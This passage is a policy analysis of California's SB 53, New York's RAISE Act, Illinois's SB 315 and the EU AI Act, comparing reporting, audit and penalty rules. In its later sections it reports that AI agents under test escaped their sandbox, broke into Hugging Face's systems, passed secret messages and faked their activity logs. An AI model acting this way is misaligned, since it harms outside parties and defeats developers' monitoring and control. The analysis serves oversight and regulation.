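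This approach got around Newsom's demand for evidence, because disclosure rules produce evidence. It was also easier for companies to accept, since they already had much of the information. The group acknowledged that publishing a risk does not reduce it, so it wanted independent evaluators to check companies' claims, with legal protection for researchers who test models without a developer's permission. It also suggested that lawmakers consider protecting employees who report dangerous conduct that breaks a company's safety policy but no law.

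Lawmakers more readily adopted the less burdensome recommendations. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. According to CSIS, lawmakers added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025, a month after the final report, but removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators also removed outside evaluation from the RAISE Act, along with whistleblower protections, while Illinois kept outside evaluation mandatory. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived the shutdown requirement.

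## Duties to publish, report and be audited: California, New York and Illinois

After the veto, Wiener dropped the duty to prevent harm and focused on disclosure in SB 53. New York followed with its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and Illinois with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The three laws share most of their wording. Each requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state.

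### The duties all three laws share

The laws give every frontier developer a few basic duties. Large frontier developers also have several heavier duties, of which the safety framework is the main one.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The framework must also address models the company uses internally, including the risk that one evades oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

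A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report needs only the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outsiders took part. Leading developers already publish a long "system card" with each model, which meets the requirement if it contains this information.

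Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, of which the law recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

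The list has a large gap, because SB 53 would not require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights of the world's best model until somebody got hurt. The bill's July 2025 version covered any unauthorised access to weights, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Lawmakers narrowed this requirement before the final vote.

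The report gives the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, and a short, plain description, and the developer can amend it later. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. California's emergency office will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, so outsiders may learn how many incidents there were but not whose models were involved.

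Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large ones also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This part of the law addresses Anthropic's 2024 complaint about misleading claims.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Transparency reports come only with a release, and a company may use its strongest model in-house long before then. The July version would have made the risk assessments public, but the final law keeps them confidential.

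### Who can be punished, and who can speak up

The penalty clauses in the California and Illinois acts apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that concealed a fatal loss of control over a model would be breaking the law, but the state's attorney general could not seek the act's penalty from it. The duties on smaller developers are therefore close to voluntary, except for the whistleblower terms.

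In California, those terms protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue and may recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must meet the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence" to prove that it would have done the same without the report.

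The protection covers dangers from any foundation model that the developer makes, including those below the compute threshold. It does not cover contractors, whom lawmakers removed in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the outside experts a developer hires to attack its models therefore have no protection under these terms.

Illinois copied most of California's whistleblower terms, while New York has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, in almost the same words, although the firm counts this as an Illinois improvement on California. The Illinois act also exempts whistleblower reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but its whistleblower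 terms are in section 20, which seems to be a drafting error.

### The three laws compared

The New York column describes the RAISE Act after its 2026 amendments.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds |
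| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Virtually identical | Same as California |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
| Receiving agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, plus the attorney general |
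| Whistleblower terms | Yes | None | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit a year later |

Some published summaries give different figures for New York. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists a threshold of 100 people and a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, but those figures seem to come from the version before the amendments. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (MultiState, 2026) reports that the final act follows California on which models it covers.

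A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will change it in the next session, and Hochul did this with RAISE. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that her signing memorandum objected to the bill's broad obligations as imposed "without adequate specificity". The legislature then repealed the article she had signed and replaced it with one largely modelled on SB 53. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

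The amendments made RAISE considerably milder. They cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline and gave the new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write regulations. That power could matter more than the deadline, because the office can fill in details without waiting for the legislature. California's lawmakers considered letting their attorney general adjust who the law covers, then settled for yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

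### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied with section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risks and the ban on false statements. Section 10 also requires the company to follow its own framework, so the auditor must compare what the company promised with what it did. If a framework says that outside biologists will test every new model before release, the auditor can ask for the test records and check their dates. The duty to report incidents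 is in a different section, so the auditor would examine it only where the framework covers incidents.

The audit report must describe and explain each material deviation and recommend improvements. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has assigned specific senior staff to carry out the framework and given them enough authority to do it. The auditor lists everyone who worked on the audit, the methods used, the kinds of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

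Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, so an auditor could not own shares in the developer. The developer pays for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

The company must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. For security, it may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and take nothing away, and it may restrict note-taking. These restrictions are sensible for details of how a company protects its model weights, but they could make an audit slow and hard to document.

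Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally describe and justify what it removed. It must keep the full version while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. Officials can ask for access, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general demand the unredacted report.

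The design has weaknesses. The company chooses its own auditor and can keep the same one indefinitely, and the state does not license auditors. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have these for company finances, but nobody has yet settled them for frontier safety. The act also sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

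The audit should still make a large practical difference to enforcement. An attorney general who suspects that a company has ignored its framework would otherwise need a whistleblower or a visible accident to find out. The Illinois act requires a qualified outsider to check the company's compliance every year and record any material deviation, and the company must then publish the report. Failing to follow the framework is penalized separately, and skipping the audit carries the same maximum penalties.

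### Why California and New York dropped the audit

In July 2025, the Assembly's privacy committee proposed an audit requirement for SB 53. It would not have started until 2030, because the committee thought the young AI auditing industry needed time to grow.

By the version of 5 September, the bill no longer required an audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns" and gives no technical reason. Other changes on the list cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Wiener had already had one bill vetoed, and removing the audit seems to have been one of the concessions made to get this one signed.

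New York's negotiators probably dropped the audit requirement from RAISE because they wanted a milder law that matched California's, which by then had no such requirement.

Illinois legislators responded to similar concerns by revising the audit requirement. Capitol News Illinois reports that the concerns came from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, a group called Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. Lawmakers clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information, and they moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. That is still two years earlier than California had planned to start.

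### No licence, no power to stop a release, no outside standard

New York and Illinois have a rule that resembles licensing. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) contains nearly the same wording.

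But the Illinois statement has to include only the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. The company doesn't have to provide evidence that a model is safe, and nothing in the act lets the agency reject a complete filing because it objects to the model. The rule is closer to registering a business than to licensing a nuclear plant. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day in both Illinois and New York (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) has the New York text). That comes to $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company the rule covers. The fees are more useful, because they make large developers share the cost of administering the act and leave the agency less exposed if the legislature doesn't fund it.

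None of the three laws gives officials the power to block a release, which was the core of SB 1047. If a developer reported in its transparency report that a new model gave expert help with a nerve agent, California could not use SB 53 to keep the model off the market. The attorney general could sue for a penalty under SB 53 only if the company had broken its framework or lied about the risk.

The laws also let each company choose its own level of safety. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten subjects, without defining an acceptable approach. One developer might promise never to release a model that helps a novice make a pathogen, while another might promise only to weigh that danger against the model's benefits. Both would comply, though the second promise would be much easier to keep.

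A company can also relax its own thresholds, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the justification. SB 53's opening findings say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats that passage almost word for word. Neither state turned this statement of intent into a duty.

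### Existing practice as law

Critics can fairly say that these laws mostly require what companies were already doing. California's legislators practically conceded this in SB 53's findings, writing that the major developers had voluntarily made publishing frameworks an industry best practice. They added that some developers' reports were not consistent or complete enough. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

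In a letter to the Assembly, Anthropic argued for SB 53 by saying it would formalise practices that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed. It warned that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models would face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. In 2024, a company that dropped its voluntary framework would have suffered some bad publicity, but a large developer now breaks California law if it drops its framework or publishes one and then ignores it.

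This reply is right about broken promises, since an attorney general can now sue a company for breaking its own written commitments. It is weaker when a company openly weakens those commitments. The law requires the company to announce the change and give reasons, which would embarrass some companies more than others.

Punishing broken promises may also encourage companies to promise less. A lawyer reviewing a framework under SB 53 has good reason to replace "we will" with "we aim to", since a vague commitment is hard to breach. The audit only partly solves this problem, because an auditor will find few deviations from a vague framework.

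The fine is too small to deter large companies much. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a far smaller share for Google. California's act sets the limit "per violation" without explaining how to count violations, so a court might find several in one badly handled release. Bad publicity, lawsuits by injured people and the risk of stricter laws probably deter the largest companies more than the fine does.

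### The votes and the companies

All three laws passed easily. California's Senate approved SB 53 by 37 votes to none early in 2025, but Wiener added most of the transparency duties after that vote. The final Senate vote, on 13 September, was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The New York Senate passed the RAISE amendments by 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 on 22 May, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026), and the House passed it by 110 to 0. The Illinois law, the strictest of the three, therefore had overwhelming support from both parties. The governor signed it about a month later, despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, according to Levi and colleagues.

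Anthropic supported SB 53 outright, after its lukewarm letter on SB 1047. It still preferred a federal law but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It liked that the new bill required disclosure instead of what it called prescriptive technical mandates. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but came to support state laws of this kind, including New York's, while still asking for a federal one. Large developers can comply fairly easily with three similar state laws based on documents they already publish.

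The trade associations were less supportive of SB 53. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The last three wrote a joint letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced.

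Their best objection was to the revenue threshold. They argued that a small company can build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's expert group had also warned against thresholds based on developer size. The criticism is sound, since a company with revenue below $500 million needs no framework, however capable its model is. But fixing this would mean giving smaller developers heavier duties, and lawmakers had just raised the threshold fivefold while trying to satisfy the bill's opponents.

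The associations also wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and said $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The objection to the fine is less convincing, because $1 million is the maximum and the amount must depend on how severe the violation is. Their concern about secrecy was stronger, because the summaries of internal risks describe weaknesses in models that nobody outside the company has seen, and spies would want that information. California's emergency office must limit access to staff who need to know. Illinois now requires similar summaries, so a second state has to protect them.

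### When a federal rule can stand in for the state one

All three states allow a company to satisfy state law by following a federal standard, though California allows this only for incident reporting. A developer that chooses a federal standard approved by the emergency office, and then fails to meet it, violates California law.

The federal standard need not be binding, because the office may approve a "guidance document" as well as a statute or regulation. If CAISI published voluntary guidance on reporting incidents that was strict enough to qualify, the federal government could not punish a developer for ignoring it. But a large developer that had chosen to follow the guidance instead of California's rule could face a state penalty of up to $1 million for failing to comply.

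The Illinois clause gives developers broader relief than California's or New York's, but on stricter conditions. It treats a developer as complying with the whole act to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard. That standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act and require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that neither California nor New York has the audit condition. Under this clause, a federal law without audits would not release developers from the Illinois audit, so Congress would have to preempt the audit requirement directly to remove it.

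The option has little practical use so far because Congress has not passed an incident-reporting law for frontier developers, and the White House's testing framework of August 2026 is secret and voluntary. Under another, less noticed federal exception, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A secrecy clause in a defence contract might then excuse a company from telling California about an incident, at least if the company could not obey both the clause and the act.

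### Bills that stalled in other states

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. Most states have not adopted such laws, and frontier AI bills in Utah, Michigan and Massachusetts stalled.

Utah's failure is the easiest to explain. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have made frontier developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. The White House told Utah's legislative leaders that it opposed the bill and did not think amendments could fix it, and the session ended without the bill becoming law. Republican leaders in Utah had more reason than Democrats in Illinois to avoid a public fight with a Republican president. Illinois's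 governor, JB Pritzker, could treat signing his state's bill as a rebuke to Trump.

Michigan's bill also came from a Republican, Sarah Lightner, who introduced it in June 2025. It would have required developers to publish safety protocols and undergo yearly outside audits. Michigan could have had an audit law before Illinois, but the bill stalled in the state House. The Massachusetts bill stalled as well, and party loyalty to Trump cannot be the reason there because Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office.

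A likelier obstacle in Massachusetts is that a fourth law of this kind would add fairly little, because people in Boston can already read any framework a developer publishes for California. A legislature with limited time may prefer to work on chatbots for children or AI in hiring, where its own residents would notice the difference. Illinois avoided this problem by adding the audit requirement, which California's law lacked.

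## What the state laws have changed so far

New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so the evidence on how such laws work in practice comes from California, where SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026. Since then, a watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and several developers' models have broken into outside computer systems. California has sued OpenAI over one of the break-ins, but the suit's main claims rest on much older laws. As of 5 December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

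### What happened to the frameworks

SB 53 leaves each developer to decide what its framework promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that regularly assesses nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. KQED reported the finding in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

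Competition between the companies would be enough to explain the retreat, so SB 53 didn't necessarily cause it. But the law didn't stop it. SB 53 only requires a large developer to explain such a change, which no law required before 2026.

It is harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a 10 August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, still listed how detailed a framework needs to be among the choices California had to make. By then, developers had been required to publish one for ten months.

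### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The model had reached that risk level, but the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release, Fortune (2026) reported.

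OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework but admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report it had published with the model, which said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy.

One weakness in this defence is that if the safety report narrowed the framework's meaning instead of explaining it, OpenAI had changed its framework, and SB 53 required it to publish the modified version with a justification. But an attorney general would have to prove that the original wording meant what the Midas Project says it meant, which is difficult because OpenAI has admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

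Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The group could not itself sue for the penalty, and there is no known public action on its complaint.

### Incident reports that outsiders cannot count

Developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents through an online portal, which large developers also use to submit summaries of risks from internal use of their models. The state's page for the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), does not give the number of filings. The reports are confidential, and the first yearly totals are not due until 2027. For now, outsiders cannot tell whether companies had no incidents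 in a given year or did not report them.

### Whether developers had to report the summer's break-ins

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed or confirmed that their models also entered real outside systems during security tests.

SB 53 requires the developer of a model to report incidents, so any duty to report the July attack would have fallen on OpenAI, not Hugging Face. The duty extends to unreleased models, since the state's form has to cover whether an incident involved internal use. Assuming the models had crossed the 10^26 threshold, OpenAI would have had to report the attack if it fit any of the four kinds of incident in the California Legislature's definition.

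1. *Access to a model's weights that results in death or injury.* The agents broke into another company's systems. No account of the attack describes anyone being hurt, so this clause does not apply.
2. *Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.* An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the routes to catastrophe in the statute, but the harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion.
3. *Loss of control that causes death or injury.* OpenAI plausibly lost control of its agents, but again without an injury.
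4. *Deception of the developer.* The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the fourth clause is debatable. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed each element of it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. They thought the exception for tests probably did not help the company, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real business. KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is therefore too broad.

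They were less sure about deception, since nobody had yet said publicly whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. In late August two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation that largely answered that question. Mission Local's summary says the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is a very clear example of subverting a developer's monitoring.

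The remaining element is an increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to meet. They noted that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions, and this attack did limited damage. But about 700 agents had joined an attack that nobody ordered. The statute doesn't specify what the increase should be measured against, so a court could rule either way.

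The state has sided with OpenAI. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said at the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He testified before METR and Redwood published their findings, but the office gave no sign of changing its position in September, when it told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. The office is probably right that the law did not clearly require a report, but a cautious company would have filed one anyway, because the report is so short.

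If the fourth clause did apply, OpenAI had 15 days to report the incident after discovering it. It publicly connected the attack to its models on 21 July, which puts the deadline at 5 August at the latest. The deadline may have been earlier, because the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The 24-hour deadline would not have applied, because it covers only incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

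Anthropic's September assessment of four such incidents found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly but had not tried to conceal anything, so the incidents don't meet SB 53's deception clause or any of its others. The Meta and Google incidents would also qualify only if the models deceived the companies or somebody was hurt. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents.

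### The same break-ins under New York and Illinois law

According to Arnold and Llerena, all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so it would still be unclear whether OpenAI had to report the July attack if it had happened in 2027. But any report would have been due sooner, because a 72-hour deadline counted from 21 July would have expired on 24 July, twelve days before California's.

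The Illinois deadline could have passed even earlier, because it runs from when a developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A company that overlooked warnings for weeks could not safely count from the day it understood them. New York's new office might explain what "materially increased" means in its regulations. In Illinois, an auditor would eventually check whether the company had followed any commitments in its framework about containing models during tests, even if the escape was not reportable.

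Arnold and Llerena's main criticism applies to all three laws. Before a developer knows whether to report, it has to know whether its model was deceptive and how much more dangerous that makes it, which is what officials would want to learn from the report. They propose requiring reports of events that are unexpected or reveal a security failure, and of model theft or loss of control even if nobody is harmed. This would produce more unimportant reports, but each would be only a few sentences long, so the extra reporting seems acceptable.

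### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

By early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced a formal investigation. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, which his office described in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, just under four months after its disclosure.

California's suit against OpenAI accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

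The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that such tests ran under strict control and constant oversight. The company maintains that it learned of the escape only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The court has not yet tested the allegations.

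The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 allows the attorney general to seek only a penalty, while Bonta is using the older laws to seek an injunction and an order to end the nuisance. SB 53 also states that its duties are in addition to those in other laws, so OpenAI cannot defend itself by showing that it had no duty to report.

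SB 53 could still have supported parts of the case. The alleged assurances about oversight might have broken its ban on misleading statements, and OpenAI might also have failed to follow its own framework. Neither violation depends on whether the attack was a critical safety incident.

Other states got involved without any frontier AI law. Attorneys general from fifteen states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records, protect employees who speak up, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. They relied on consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. SB 53 therefore seems to deserve little credit for the states' response to the most serious incident of its first year.

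### What the state can check and punish

California clearly has enough lawyers for one large case, since the complaint lists eight besides Bonta. He told Reuters, in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), that he was building an AI accountability programme, but his office was then occupied with sexual images generated by xAI's chatbot. The office has to divide its attention between frontier safety and harms that produce many more complaints.

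Technical skill is scarcer. The most detailed public account of the July attack came from METR and Redwood, which could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. SB 53 requires the emergency office to review the incident reports it receives but does not let it demand documents or inspect a laboratory. The office depends on the attorney general's subpoenas for that.

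The act also appropriated no money and, unlike the New York and Illinois laws, charges developers no fee. The office has hired at least one expert, Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report. The companies recruit from the same small group. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group and also worked on the report, has gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers is now at OpenAI.

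If a court decided that OpenAI should have reported the July attack, the maximum penalty for that violation would be $1 million, which a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The higher maximum for later violations in New York and Illinois would be about half an hour's revenue.

### Attempts to widen the reporting duty

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

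Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the yearly review of its definitions does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to pass another law to change it.

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). SB 53 gives them little authority to do so, because it authorises regulations only on substitute federal reporting standards. The same month he signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI systems' safety risks (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). The framework may in time give California the outside assessors it lacked in July.

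## European Union law as a binding regime for US developers

California's emergency office decided that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required that report, but they warn that future incidents may not have to be reported.

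### How the Act reaches an American company

The Act puts its duties on "providers". According to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the location of the company's headquarters makes no difference. OpenAI could train a model in Texas, run it on servers in Virginia and still be bound by the Act once it offered the model to people in France.

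A provider based outside the Union must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). Officials can then address demands to someone within their reach.

### Duties for models with systemic risk

According to the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Providers of these models have fairly light duties. They must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

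The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. CSIS used public estimates from the research group Epoch AI to count three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The European presumption therefore covered about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10^26. Both counts are probably low, because developers rarely publish their training compute.

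Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the European market, and be able to spread widely, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. It can concern public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a dollar amount. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and hacking, which the state laws also cover, and adds harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

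A provider of such a model has five extra duties:

1. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will.
2. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and document them.
3. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks.
4. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them.
5. It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

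The first duty gives EU regulators early warning of large training runs. The US government lost such warning when Trump revoked Biden's executive order. The third duty goes further than SB 53, under which no official can object that a developer has failed to mitigate a risk. The AI Office could do so if, for example, a developer openly released a model that gave expert help with a nerve agent.

But Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough. CSIS notes that all these duties are broadly worded and lack detailed compliance measures, because legislators thought the technology was too new for such detail. They left it to a code of practice.

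### What signing the Code of Practice gives a company

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, after 13 independent experts drafted it with advice from companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter covers only those with systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which reduces their paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Under *Article 55*, a company that does not sign must show "alternative adequate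 means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The code differs from the promises American developers made to the White House because a company that abandons it must still obey the Act.

The Safety and Security chapter requires a safety framework much like California's. It also requires outside evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. Companies complained that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The companies were right that the Act allows them to do their own evaluations, but signing the code is voluntary, and they may propose another way to comply.

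Signatories also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, which CSIS lists as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody gets hurt, so the code covers an incident that SB 53 leaves out. OpenAI's five-day deadline for reporting the Hugging Face attack, counted from 21 July, was 26 July, ten days before California's latest possible deadline.

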